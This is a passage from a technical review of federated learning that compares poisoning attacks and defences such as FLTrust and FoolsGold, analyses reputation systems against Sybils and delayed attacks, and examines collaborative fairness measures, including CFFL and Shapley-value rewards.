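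The number of rounds seems a more likely explanation. PoisonedFL builds up its effect over many rounds, and the original MNIST test ran for 6,000, compared with 275 in *XFED*. However, *XFED* used a learning rate 100 times as high on MNIST and so took larger steps, which means the round counts aren't directly comparable. The two studies also disagree about Multi-Krum. On MNIST, PoisonedFL lowered its accuracy by 73 points in one and 4.7 in the other, which suggests a general difference in set-up or implementation rather than one specific to FLTrust. Running the same code for 275 and for 6,000 rounds would do much to show whether the number of rounds explains the disagreement.

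Until someone does, it would be unwise to dismiss either result. Xie and colleagues had a new attack to promote, but two of them were attacking their own earlier defence and presumably knew how to run it properly. *XFED* comes from a team independent of FLTrust, but that team had a rival attack to promote and reason to be satisfied when PoisonedFL did badly.

### How many clients can an attacker really control?

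All of these experiments give the attacker a large share of the clients. In a system with a million phones, 20% is 200,000 devices. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that this is unrealistic. *XFED* summarises their argument as being that coordinating so many compromised devices costs too much and is too likely to be detected. Xie and colleagues cite the same work when they say that attackers cannot afford to compromise a large fraction of genuine clients in production systems.

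The objection matters because an attacker with a small share of clients would be absent from many rounds. If an attacker controls 1,000 clients out of a million and the server samples 500 per round, about 60% of rounds would include no malicious client, and the average would be 0.5 per round. *XFED* and Xie and colleagues tested shares down to 1%, ten times the share in this example, so their results don't show what happens in such a system.

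Xie and colleagues reply that the attacker can register fake phones instead of compromising real ones, using software that emulates Android devices on an ordinary computer. This makes it much cheaper to control a large share of the clients wherever anyone can join. *XFED* answers that fake clients still have to pass whatever checks the operator runs on new devices. The strength of Xie and colleagues' argument therefore depends on the operator's registration process, which none of these experiments model.

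*XFED* answers the objection about collusion much better than the one about scale. It proposes malware that acts alone on each infected device, so the attackers don't need to coordinate or create network traffic that might give them away. They would still have to infect 200,000 phones, though. *XFED* cites real malware campaigns that worked silently on individual devices, but offers no evidence that one has ever reached a fifth of the clients in a federated system.

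Researchers agree more about banks and hospitals. Xie and colleagues accept that clients are harder to compromise or fake when a few verified institutions train together, and *XFED* considers coordinated poisoning unrealistic there. Yet most of *XFED*'s experiments use this cross-silo setting, while its example of a realistic attack involves phones. In a consortium of 30 hospitals, 20% of clients would be six hospitals. A more plausible threat is one hospital that is compromised or has faulty software, which is about 3% of clients.

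The two sides also disagree about whether ordinary averaging is good enough. *XFED* attributes to *Back to the Drawing Board* the conclusion that FedAvg alone can protect real systems, and rejects it. The conclusion is literally false, because one enormous update ruins a plain average, but a server can easily prevent that by limiting the length of every update. Xie and colleagues tested such a limit, following *Back to the Drawing Board* in setting it at the average length of the honest updates. PoisonedFL still drove the error on MNIST to 90%. But the attacker controlled 17% of all clients, so the result doesn't refute someone who thinks an attacker couldn't control that many.

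Strict registration reduces the share of clients an attacker can control, whichever defence the server runs. FLTrust is most useful when the operator can't enforce registration well, but PoisonedFL also applies most directly to these open systems.

### What a claim of robustness must specify

To be testable, the claim that "FLTrust tolerates 60% malicious clients" must specify what the attacker knows and what it tries to do with that knowledge. The attacker that saw everything did far less damage than the one that saw only the global models, because the first planned one round at a time. The claim must therefore also specify how long training lasted, whether the attacker planned across rounds, and how hard it searched.

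Any share of fake clients needs a stated denominator. Xie and colleagues report 20% fake clients, but they count them relative to genuine clients, so the share of all clients is 17%. The number of clients sampled per round and the root dataset also matter. For the root dataset, the useful figures are the number of examples per class and the balance between classes, rather than the total number of examples.

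The claim also needs to state the attacker's goal, because the adaptive attack, PoisonedFL and *XFED* are all untargeted, and none of the three papers tests a backdoor designed to get past FLTrust. Finally, the claim needs a threshold for success, because a ten-point loss of accuracy might be tolerable in a keyboard but unacceptable in a cancer test.

The strongest claim the evidence supports is quite narrow. FLTrust kept its error at 0.04 under an untargeted attack with 60% of clients malicious. The attacker could see everything but planned only one round ahead. The test used IID images of handwritten digits, about ten clean root images per digit, and 100 clients that all took part in each of 2,000 rounds.

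## How does a reputation carry evidence from one round to the next?

Unlike FLTrust, a reputation system keeps a record for each client and revises it after every round in which the client takes part.

### What memory adds

One round is weak evidence about a client because its update depends partly on which examples it happened to draw. Bouchiha and Blanc (2026), in *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, measured how often several filters misjudge clients. On non-IID Fashion-MNIST, Multi-Krum rejected 96% of the malicious updates in a backdoor attack, but also about a quarter of the honest ones. A server that expelled clients after one rejection would soon lose its honest clients as well as the malicious ones.

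Suppose the server waits for ten rounds and suspends only clients that the filter rejected at least seven times. If the filter's errors are independent from round to round, the server will suspend about 0.4% of honest clients and miss about 0.04% of malicious ones.

The independence matters because a filter may reject an honest client with unusual data in every round for the same reason, and ten rounds of memory then only reinforce the mistake. Bouchiha and Blanc's reputation results cannot show this problem, because they simulated the scores by drawing each round's verdict at random from the filter's measured error rates. The scores therefore follow almost directly from those rates. Honest clients finished with an average reputation of 0.80 under Multi-Krum, but 0.68 under FLAME, which rejected 41% of honest updates. Under AutoDFL, which caught only half of the malicious updates, attackers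 finished at 0.42.

### The parts of a reputation system

Every client needs a starting score. *Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks* (Kang, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) starts every client at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) starts every client at 1. After each round, an update rule combines the old score with new evidence about the client, such as whether a filter accepted its model update. Decay makes older rounds count for less.

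The evidence can be coarse. In *Fast, Private, and Protected*, the server checks only whether the merged model's error has risen. If it has, every client in that round loses reputation, including honest clients grouped with an attacker. Clients regain reputation slowly through later successful rounds.

The operator also sets a threshold and decides what happens to clients below it. Kang and colleagues suggest that the operator could base the threshold on the mean and standard deviation of the candidates' scores. *FLARE* (2025) adjusts the threshold to the state of the model and to past attacks, and reduces the weight of suspicious clients before excluding them.

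The harshest consequence is removing the client. In *Detection and Prevention Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022), blacklisting two clients in the third round lowered the final model's accuracy, probably because the model lost their training data. Removal also doesn't undo the client's effect on earlier rounds. *FedTrident* (2026) therefore subtracts an expelled client's earlier updates from the model, and includes a correction term because the honest clients computed their later updates from the corrupted model.

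Lowering a client's weight keeps its data in use but is a weak defence by itself, because a large enough update can still dominate a weighted average. A system that relies on lowering weights also needs to limit how large an update can be or check the merged model.

### Moving averages and counts

The simplest update rule is the exponential moving average:

$$R_i^t = \lambda R_i^{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\, s_i^t$$

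Here $R_i^t$ is client $i$'s reputation after round $t$, $s_i^t$ is the round's evidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is the share of the old score that is kept. Evidence from $k$ rounds ago has weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^k$. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the latest 14 rounds carry about half of the weight. RFFL uses a rule of this kind and expels clients whose reputation falls below a threshold. *Federated Learning Incentive Mechanism under Buyers' Auction Market* (2023) allows any two weights in place of $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, but if they do not add up to 1, the score is no longer on the same scale as the evidence.

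A beta reputation counts good and bad rounds instead. In the version by Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, each client starts with a good count $a$ and a bad count $b$ of 1. After a round with outcome $o$ (1 for good, 0 for bad), the counts and the reputation $r$ become

$$a \leftarrow \lambda a + o, \qquad b \leftarrow \lambda b + (1-o), \qquad r = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The quantity $u = 1/(a+b)$ measures uncertainty, which distinguishes a newcomer from a client with a long, mixed record when both have a score of 0.5. *Hire When You Need to* (2023) had already used discounted counts of this kind to choose participants.

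The table follows one client through four good rounds and two bad ones, with $\lambda = 0.95$ and a starting value of 0.5 for both rules.

| Round | Outcome | Moving average | Beta reputation | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Good | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 2 | Good | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 3 | Good | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| 4 | Good | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
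| 5 | Bad | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| 6 | Bad | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The beta reputation changes quickly while there is little evidence. As rounds accumulate, $a+b$ approaches $1/(1-\lambda) = 20$, after which each new round has a weight of one twentieth, as in the moving average. The choice between the two rules therefore matters mainly for new clients. The beta rule lets both honest newcomers and patient attackers build a good reputation in a few rounds.

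Kang and colleagues use subjective logic, a framework that splits an opinion about a client into belief, distrust and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Belief is $(1-u)\,a/(a+b)$, distrust is $(1-u)\,b/(a+b)$, and the reputation is

$$T = (1-u)\,\frac{a}{a+b} + \gamma u$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how much of the uncertainty is credited to the client. The counts $a$ and $b$ start at zero here. If $u$ were $2/(a+b+2)$ and $\gamma$ were one half, $T$ would equal $(a+1)/(a+b+2)$, which is the beta reputation without decay.

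But Kang and colleagues set $u$ to the probability that a data packet fails to arrive, so it measures the quality of the connection rather than the amount of evidence. With $u = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, a single good interaction raises a client's reputation from 0.5 to 0.95, and it is still 0.95 after a hundred. Their full scheme partly compensates by giving more weight to recent interactions and to clients that the server deals with often.

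### FoolsGold compares whole histories

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduces FoolsGold, which stores a vector for each client instead of a score. FoolsGold reduces the weight of clients whose updates are too alike, on the assumption that honest clients have different data and Sybils share one goal. Krum does the opposite and favours updates that lie close together.

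1. The server adds up all the updates that each client has ever sent, giving a history $H_i$.
2. It computes the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ between every two histories. Only parameters that matter to the model's output count. The highest similarity for client $i$ is $v_i$.
3. If $v_j > v_i$, it multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$. This "pardoning" protects an honest client that slightly resembles a group of Sybils.
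4. It gives each client a weight of $1 - \max_j c_{ij}$ and divides all the weights by the largest one.
5. It replaces each weight $x$ with $\kappa\left(\ln\frac{x}{1-x} + 0.5\right)$, limited to between 0 and 1, where $\kappa$ is a constant. It multiplies the clients' updates by these weights and adds them to the model.

Suppose the histories of two Sybils have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Honest client A has a similarity of 0.3 with each Sybil, and honest client B has a similarity of 0.05 with each. A and B have a similarity of 0.1 with each other. Pardoning lowers A's similarity to the Sybils from 0.3 to 0.09. After step 4, the weights are 0.02 for each Sybil, 0.93 for A and 1 for B. With $\kappa = 1$, step 5 turns any weight below about 0.38 into 0 and any above about 0.62 into 1, so the Sybils are excluded and both honest clients count in full. Without step 5, a thousand such Sybils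 would still have a combined weight of about 20.

Fung and colleagues tested this on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding one digit. Under plain averaging, two Sybils that labelled 1s as 7s made the model misread 96% of 1s. FoolsGold stopped the same attack from 990 Sybils. It did worst against a lone attacker, whose updates don't resemble any other client's. They recommend adding Multi-Krum for that case, and the combination stopped a lone attacker and five Sybils acting at once.

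The evidence that the history helps comes from one comparison. Five Sybils trained on single examples and mixed honest data with poisoned data to make their updates noisy, and their attack succeeded unless the defence used the history. Most of these experiments, including the one with 990 Sybils, compared only the current round's updates, so they don't show whether the history helps.

An attacker who knows how FoolsGold works can exploit its memory of past updates. Sybils can compute how similar their own histories are, send noise while the similarity is above a chosen limit, and poison only when it is below. In Fung and colleagues' test with two Sybils, FoolsGold caught them when the limit was above 0.27. At a limit of 0.01 they escaped, but they sent poison so rarely that the attacker would need at least ten Sybils for every honest client with opposing data.

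FoolsGold also scales badly. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients, and that the server must store all the vectors. A thousand clients require about 500,000 comparisons.

### Learning when to trust

The rules above are fixed in advance. Palit (2025), in *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, trains a small neural network to decide in each round whether to raise, lower or hold each client's trust. The network sees three signals for each client: its cosine similarity with the global model, how far its length is from the median, and how much it changes accuracy on a validation set held by the server. It also sees a running estimate, updated by Bayes' rule, of whether the client is malicious. Trust then changes by the rule

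$$TS_i \leftarrow TS_i\,(1 - 0.3\,A_i + 0.2\,C_i)$$

where $A_i$ is a combined anomaly score and $C_i$ measures the quality of the contribution.

The network learns by trial and error from a reward that rises with accuracy and correct penalties, and falls with unnecessary penalties and successful attacks. Computing this reward requires knowing which clients are malicious, which is possible in a simulation but not in a live system.

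Palit tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, five active per round, and a backdoor attack by 20% of participants. The table gives averages over five runs of 50 rounds. In the last column, 0.5 means the system ranks malicious clients above honest ones no more often than chance.

| Controller | Accuracy (%) | Backdoor success (%) | Detection (ROC-AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network (the proposed method) | 61.5 | 41.4 | 0.53 |
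| Linear Q-learning | 16.0 | 30.4 | 0.57 |
| Policy gradient | 15.9 | 26.9 | 0.51 |
| Random choices | 16.3 | 36.1 | 0.51 |

Palit claims a substantial improvement over fixed aggregation rules, but the experiments include no such rule, not even plain averaging. The other controllers are weak baselines whose models did barely better than guessing, possibly because the published formula multiplies each client's model by its trust score without rescaling the total. If every client's trust score were 0.9, the combined model's parameters would shrink by a tenth in every round.

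The proposed method did not contain the backdoor either. The backdoor's success rate rose from 1% in the first round to 20% in the tenth and 43% in the fiftieth, while detection fell from 0.73 to 0.50. The memory did not help, perhaps because the simulation reassigns the malicious role in each round according to a "vulnerability score", so a client's past may be a poor guide to its next update.

### Good conduct, then an attack

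An attacker can behave well until it has a high reputation and then start poisoning the model. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) names this as a standard risk of reputation systems. It also names collusion as a standard risk in systems where clients grade their peers, since clients can agree to praise one another.

Decay limits how much an attacker can benefit from past good conduct. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a reputation of 1 falls below 0.5 after 14 bad rounds, however many good rounds came before. If the system counted all rounds equally, a client with a thousand good rounds would need about a thousand bad ones to fall that far. But decay also reduces the weight of past attacks, so a client that attacks in one round out of four keeps an average reputation of 0.75.

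FLARE makes reputation fall faster than it rises, so this kind of alternation lowers a client's score more. Suppose a good round closes 5% of the gap to 1 and a bad round removes 20% of the score. The client that attacks in one round out of four then averages only 0.43. An honest client that the filter wrongly rejects in one round out of four averages the same, and that was roughly Multi-Krum's error rate in Bouchiha and Blanc's tests.

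Three experiments changed a client's behaviour partway through. Kang and colleagues had a worker behave well for six tasks and then misbehave with a probability of 0.8. Its reputation began to fall immediately, and fell most sharply at first under their weighted scheme, but six tasks is a short time to build up credit. In *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021), a good peer turned malicious at epoch 100, and its reputation took until about epoch 260 to fall to the level of the other bad peers. The reputation of a bad peer that reformed, also at epoch 100, took until about epoch 360 to match that of the good ones.

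Bouchiha and Blanc delayed a backdoor attack until round 30 or round 60 of 100. Their defence blocked it, but so did the same filter without reputation, and the attack's success rate differed by at most 0.001 between the two. The delay mostly hurt honest clients, as Multi-Krum's false rejections rose from 7% with an immediate attack to 26% with one that began at round 60. Bouchiha and Blanc think this happened because the attackers had more time to blend in. A simpler explanation is that Multi-Krum had to reject 7 of the 20 clients in every round, whether or not anyone was attacking. With no attackers, it rejected 35%, exactly 7 out of 20. A reputation built on such a filter records evidence against honest clients in every round without an attack.

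Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not analysed an attacker who builds up a reputation before using it.

### New names and many names

A client with a bad record benefits from rejoining under a new identity whenever newcomers start with a higher score than its current one. Starting newcomers at 1 gives such an attacker the largest benefit, while starting them at 0 removes the incentive but gives honest newcomers no influence.

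Jia and colleagues give each new identity a reputation of 0.5. For its first 100 cycles, it cannot coordinate aggregation or take part in the most important votes. A separate rule bars any client from sensitive operations while its uncertainty is above 0.1, which by their formula lasts until its twelfth rated round. Neither rule stops a new identity from sending updates, and at 0.5 its updates carry 59% of the weight of those from an established client at 0.85. A client that leaves keeps its reputation only if it returns within 100 cycles, so an attacker could apparently clear a bad record by staying away longer.

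Many fake identities (Sybils) are a harder problem, because an attacker can offset the low weight of each one by creating more. Jia and colleagues added 300 Sybils to 1,000 honest nodes that vote on whether to accept each new model. The network reached the right decision 84.2% of the time when votes were weighted by reputation, 62.8% when each new identity had to solve a computational puzzle, and 47.6% when votes depended on an initial stake. The Sybils made up 23% of the identities but held only about 15% of the reputation-weighted vote, assuming honest nodes had an average reputation of 0.85. Under the same assumption, about 840 Sybils would hold a third of the weight and could block any decision that needs a 67% majority. The experiment did not test poisoned updates.

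FoolsGold's strengths and weaknesses are the opposite of a reputation's, because it spots Sybils with the same goal more easily when there are more of them. Combining the two would make up for some of the weaknesses of each, but the server would have to compare clients' updates in pairs.

### Clients seen once, and honest newcomers

A server cannot use past behaviour to judge a client that takes part only once. If it samples 500 phones per round from a million, each phone takes part about once in 2,000 rounds, and its reputation is still at the starting value when its only update arrives. None of the reputation experiments described here tests this situation. Jia and colleagues chose 100 of 200 training nodes in each round, and Palit chose five of ten clients. An operator could invite the same phones more often to build up their records, but the model would then learn from fewer people.

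Honest newcomers face a milder form of the same problem. Kang and colleagues propose that the server select only clients whose reputation is above a threshold. If that threshold were higher than the starting value, newcomers could never be selected unless they could earn a reputation elsewhere. The scheme lets newcomers bring recommendations from other organisations that have trained models with them, although those organisations may collude.

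Jia and colleagues choose participants for training by a selection score instead of a strict reputation threshold. Reputation makes up 30% of the score, and the rest depends on hardware, current load and network delay. Newcomers with fast machines can therefore be selected, but so can attackers with fast machines. When Jia and colleagues gave reputation more weight, fewer rounds succeeded, which they attribute to excessive penalties for newcomers.

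Treating newcomers gently also leaves the system exposed at the start, when every node is new. In Jia and colleagues' deployment, the reputations of honest and unreliable nodes took about 50 of the run's 100 rounds to separate, and until then the system performed about as well as FedAvg. When 20% of nodes reversed their updates, its final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 72.6%, compared with 73.1% for FLTrust, though each figure comes from a single run. To judge the updates, the system also needed a public benchmark of 5,000 clean, labelled images, 50 times the size of FLTrust's usual root dataset.

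## What is collaborative fairness, and how can it be paid in model quality?

A reputation can determine what a client receives as well as how much its update counts. *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* (Lyu, Xu and Wang, 2020) gives the example of several banks that want to train a model together to predict the credit scores of small and medium-sized firms. The largest bank has the most data and would improve the model most. Under FedAvg, its smaller rivals would receive the same model and might take some of its customers, so it may refuse to join.

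The other banks could pay it money, but *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out that such projects often have no clear source of revenue, and that some participants with valuable data could not afford a fee. The project can instead pay in model quality by giving each participant its own version of the model, with better versions for those who contribute more.

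### Correlating contributions with rewards

The usual measure of collaborative fairness is the Pearson correlation between what participants contribute and what they receive:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ is participant $i$'s standalone accuracy, which it reaches by training only on its own data, and $y_i$ is the accuracy of the model it finally receives. The result lies between −1 and 1, and most papers multiply it by 100. Standalone accuracy is convenient because it doesn't depend on the method under test, so all methods can be compared against the same baseline.

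*A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* (Xu and Lyu, 2021) illustrates the measure with three participants who contribute 1, 2 and 10. Rewards of 2, 3 and 4 give a correlation of 0.912, because they are in the right order but understate the third participant's lead. The correlation rises to 1 with rewards of 2, 4 and 20, because these are exactly proportional to the contributions.

If everyone receives the same model, the rewards don't vary and the correlation is undefined. To give FedAvg a score, Lyu and colleagues had participants upload and download in turn, which left them with slightly different models. The scores on MNIST were 3 with five participants, −50 with ten and 60 with twenty. Such swings are expected when the differences between models are mostly noise. The correlation between unrelated numbers is typically about 0.5 above or below zero with five participants and 0.33 with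 ten.

### CFFL, step by step

Lyu and colleagues' own system, CFFL, needs a validation dataset on the server. Each round has six steps.

1. Every participant trains on its own data, limits each entry of its update to between −0.01 and 0.01, and uploads either the whole update or only the largest tenth of its entries.
2. The server combines the uploads, giving more weight to participants with more data (or with more classes, if that is how their datasets differ).
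3. It adds each upload separately to a copy of the model and measures the validation accuracy $a_j$.
4. It turns this accuracy into a score, $c_j = \sinh(5\,a_j / \sum_k a_k)$. The hyperbolic sine grows faster than a straight line, so it widens the gap between good and poor uploads.
5. It averages the score with the participant's past reputation and rescales all the reputations to add up to 1. It then removes anyone whose reputation is below a third of an equal share (a sixth if the datasets differ in their classes).
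6. Each remaining participant downloads part of the combined update, largest entries first. Its portion is its reputation divided by the highest reputation, multiplied by its dataset size (or number of classes) divided by the largest one.

The participant adds the downloaded entries to its own update, after a correction to avoid counting its own contribution twice.

Suppose three banks start with equal reputations and hold 1,000, 500 and 100 records.

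| Bank | Validation accuracy | Share of total accuracy | Score after sinh | New reputation | Portion downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.9 | 0.50 | 6.05 | 0.61 | 100% |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.33 | 2.55 | 0.27 | 23% |
| Small | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 2% |

The removal threshold is 0.11, so the small bank only just stays in. It receives very little because its small dataset and low reputation both reduce its share. The algorithm does not check the dataset sizes that banks report, so a bank could get a larger share by overstating how much data it has.

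Two parts of the published algorithm have less effect than they appear to. The sinh function turns the 3:1 accuracy ratio between the large and small banks into 6.5:1, but with 20 participants, each with about a twentieth of the total, the same ratio would become only about 3.1:1. The averaging in step 5 gives old reputations less than half the weight because they add up to 1, while the new scores in the example add up to 9.5. The old reputations therefore count for about 10% in the example, and would count for about 17% with 20 similar participants.

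On MNIST with datasets of different sizes, Lyu and colleagues report fairness scores between 96 and 100. With 20 participants, the best model under CFFL was 93.3% accurate, compared with 90.6% when the same participant trained alone and 96.3% under FedAvg. The large bank therefore gains by joining, but gives up three points of accuracy to keep its rivals behind. On a census dataset with five participants, the gain over training alone was only 0.03 points.

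Early in training, CFFL also isolated a free-rider that uploaded random values, and it did so without harming accuracy. The test conditions were generous, however, because the validation set was 10% of the training examples. For MNIST that would be 6,000 images, while the five participants in the smallest experiment had 3,000 between them.

### What a participant adds to the others

CFFL scores each upload separately, without asking whether another participant has already supplied the same information. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, takes this into account. Imagine that the participants join a project one at a time. Each newcomer raises the value of the model that the group can train, and its Shapley value is the average increase over all possible orders of joining:

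$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \big[\, v(S_{\pi,i} \cup \{i\}) - v(S_{\pi,i}) \,\big]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the value of the model that group $S$ can train, and $S_{\pi,i}$ is the group that joined before $i$ in the order $\pi$.

In an example from Sim and colleagues, one party's data are worth 7, another's 5, and the two combined 8. The stronger party adds 7 if it joins first and 3 if it joins second, an average of 5. The weaker party adds 5 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, an average of 3. If the reward were money, the stronger party would receive 5 and the weaker party 3.

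But several parties can receive copies of the same model, so the rewards don't have to add up to 8. Sim and colleagues therefore require that at least one party receive the best possible model, and that nobody receive a worse model than it could train alone. They also require four kinds of fairness. A party with useless data should receive nothing, and parties that contribute equally should receive equal rewards. If one party adds more than another to some group, and no less to any group, it should receive more than the other. A party that improves its data should also receive more than before.

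Scaling the Shapley values up until the stronger party gets 8 gives the weaker one 4.8, which is less than the 5 it could have had alone. Sim and colleagues solve this with an adjustable exponent:

$$r_i = \left(\frac{\phi_i}{\phi_{\max}}\right)^{\rho} v(N)$$

Here $\rho$ is a setting between 0 and 1, unrelated to the correlation above, and $v(N)$ is the value of everyone's combined data. The weaker party receives 4.8 with $\rho = 1$, 5.0 with $\rho = 0.92$, 6.2 with $\rho = 0.5$ and the full 8 with $\rho = 0$. The stronger party receives 8 in every case, so a lower $\rho$ reduces its lead but not the quality of its model. A still stricter condition, that no subgroup could do better by training separately, may require an even lower $\rho$.

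Sim and colleagues value data by how much it reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters. They avoid using a validation dataset because the parties may not agree on one. One hospital may care most about predictions for women and another about predictions for young patients. To make a party's model worse by the right amount, they add noise to everyone else's data before training that model. This requires a central party that holds all the raw data, which federated learning is meant to avoid, so their conditions are more useful here than their mechanism. Less uncertainty also doesn't guarantee better predictions. In some of their experiments, the collaboration made a party's predictions worse about 15% of the time.

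The four fairness conditions don't lead to a single rule. In *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025) replace the increase $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ with the relative increase $v(S \cup \{i\})/v(S) - 1$, and count it as zero for whoever joins first. They prove that this rule satisfies the same conditions, two of them in a slightly weaker form. Choosing a rule therefore takes a further judgement about what counts as a contribution.

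Their case for preferring ratios is less convincing. They argue that the additive rule rewards an improvement from 90% to 92% more than one from 10% to 20%, but the additive gain is 2 points in the first case and 10 in the second. They also report that weaker participants fare better under the ratio rule in an example with seven participants. But with $\rho = 1$, the published formulas give the weakest participant there 13% of the strongest one's reward under the ratio rule and 22% under the additive rule. In Sim and colleagues' two-party example, the weaker party would receive 1.9 under the ratio rule instead of 4.8. The ratio rule does not count what a party can do alone, which is the source of much of a weaker party's additive value.

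### A cheap Shapley value from cosines

An exact Shapley value needs the value of every possible group, and there are $2^n$ of them. Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning*, make the calculation affordable and remove the need for a validation dataset. They rescale every participant's update to the same length and define the value of a group as the cosine similarity between the group's combined update and everyone's combined update. The Shapley value for this definition is the cosine gradient Shapley value. They then approximate it by the cosine between participant $i$'s own update $u_i$ and the aggregate $u_N$:

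$$\phi_i \approx \psi_i = \cos(u_i, u_N)$$

This takes one dot product per participant, and the server rescales the results so that only their proportions matter.

Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error, but it is too loose to be useful. If $\Gamma$ is the common length of the updates and every dot product $u_i \cdot u_N$ is at least $1/I$ in size, the error is at most $I\Gamma^2$, apart from a scaling factor. They conclude that the error shrinks with the square of $\Gamma$. However, the aggregate is a weighted average of vectors of length $\Gamma$, so no dot product can exceed $\Gamma^2$. This means that $I$ is at least $1/\Gamma^2$, so the bound is never below 1. The exact values of all the participants sum to 1, so an error of that size could hide any difference between them.

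The condition also fails for an update at a right angle to the aggregate. Xu and colleagues treat such an update as a sign of low quality, though an honest participant with unusual data could send one. In their numerical test, the approximation had smaller errors than a standard sampling method. But the test used random vectors, which all contribute about equally, so it doesn't show how well the approximation separates good participants from poor ones.

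The server keeps a moving average $r_i$ of each participant's $\psi_i$, which works as a reputation, and uses it to weight the updates. For the reward, it sends participant $i$ only the largest entries of the aggregate and sets the rest to zero. The portion that the participant receives is

$$\frac{\tanh(\beta r_i)}{\max_j \tanh(\beta r_j)}$$

where $\beta$ is the degree of altruism. As $\beta$ grows, all the portions approach 100% and everyone receives the same update. In the range that Xu and colleagues tested, from 1 to 2, it has little effect. If the highest reputation is 0.3, a participant with 0.1 receives 34% of the entries with $\beta = 1$ and 37% with $\beta = 2$. It would take a $\beta$ of about 20 to raise this to 96%.

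The mechanism worked as intended in an experiment with five participants, who each held 600 MNIST images. Three of them had wrong labels on 20%, 40% and 60% of their images, and received on average 65%, 32% and 17% of the aggregated update, respectively. The two with clean labels received 97% and 99%. The participants with more wrong labels also ended up with models further from the server's.

Xu and colleagues also give a theorem that better contributors reach a lower training loss. Its proof assumes the loss is $L$-smooth and $\mu$-strongly convex with $L \le \mu$. Any such function has $L \ge \mu$, so the two must be equal, and the loss must be a bowl with the same curvature in every direction. The theorem also assumes that the better contributor's model is already closer to the server's than its rival's, by at least twice the length of its latest reward, so it doesn't explain how the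 better contributor would get ahead. The evidence for the method is in the experiments.

### High scores for poor models

The correlation stays the same if every reward falls by the same amount or shrinks by the same factor. For contributions of 1, 2 and 10, accuracies of 90.1%, 90.2% and 91.0% are perfectly fair by this measure, and so are 10.1%, 10.2% and 11.0%. A large bank might consider the first set too equal, and every bank would reject the second.

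This has happened in practice. Xu and Lyu re-ran CFFL as a baseline for RFFL, their next reputation system. The table gives results on MNIST for ten participants with equal amounts of data but different numbers of classes. The last row comes from Xu and colleagues' paper.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Best participant (%) | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 53 | 92 | – |
| FedAvg | 53 | 93 | 64.5 |
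| CFFL | 34 | 44 | 81.2 |
| Cosine gradient Shapley, $\beta = 1$ | 74 | 95 | 94.5 |

CFFL scored 81 on fairness, although its participants' models were on average 19 points less accurate than the ones they could have trained alone. The best participant got a model with 44% accuracy, compared with 92% from training alone. This reward scheme would fail Sim and colleagues' condition that nobody should do worse than they would alone.

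The re-run is weaker evidence about CFFL itself. Lyu and colleagues had found that, with the same kind of split, every participant did better with CFFL than by training alone. For five participants with datasets of different sizes, their paper gives fairness scores of about 99, while the re-run gives 18. The original used a fully connected network and the re-run a convolutional one, with a different training schedule, and neither paper investigates the discrepancy. Two of CFFL's three designers carried out the re-run, so they presumably knew how to set CFFL up, but they were also promoting its successor.

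The FedAvg row is also odd because its average and best accuracies differ. They would be equal if all ten participants held the same model. The figures may describe the participants' models after further local training, in which case they understate what FedAvg can do. Xu and colleagues report the same rounded accuracies in the same setting, but give FedAvg a fairness score of 24.1 instead of 64.5.

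The fairness score can also be very low when all participants receive accurate models. With five participants and datasets of different sizes, the cosine method reached an average accuracy of 96% and a best of 97% with both $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, but the fairness score was 99.6 with $\beta = 1$ and −34.0 with $\beta = 2$. Changing $\beta$ barely affects how much each participant downloads, so it probably doesn't explain the drop. When the models are almost equally good, a few misclassified test images can decide how they rank.

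### The only participant with a rare class

Standalone accuracy measures how well a participant does without the others, which differs from how much the others gain from that participant. Sim and colleagues note that a small dataset can be very valuable to others if it is distinct, and that a large one is worth less if others hold similar data. They show that rewarding each party based only on the value of its own data violates two of the paper's four fairness conditions.

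Suppose hospitals A and B hold identical data on a common disease and hospital C holds the only data on a rare one. Each hospital can recognise only the disease it has seen, and the test set contains equal numbers of cases of each disease. For the cosine calculation, suppose A and B each send the update (1, 0) and C sends (0, 1).

| Measure of contribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
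| Shapley value based on accuracy | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Cosine gradient Shapley value | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

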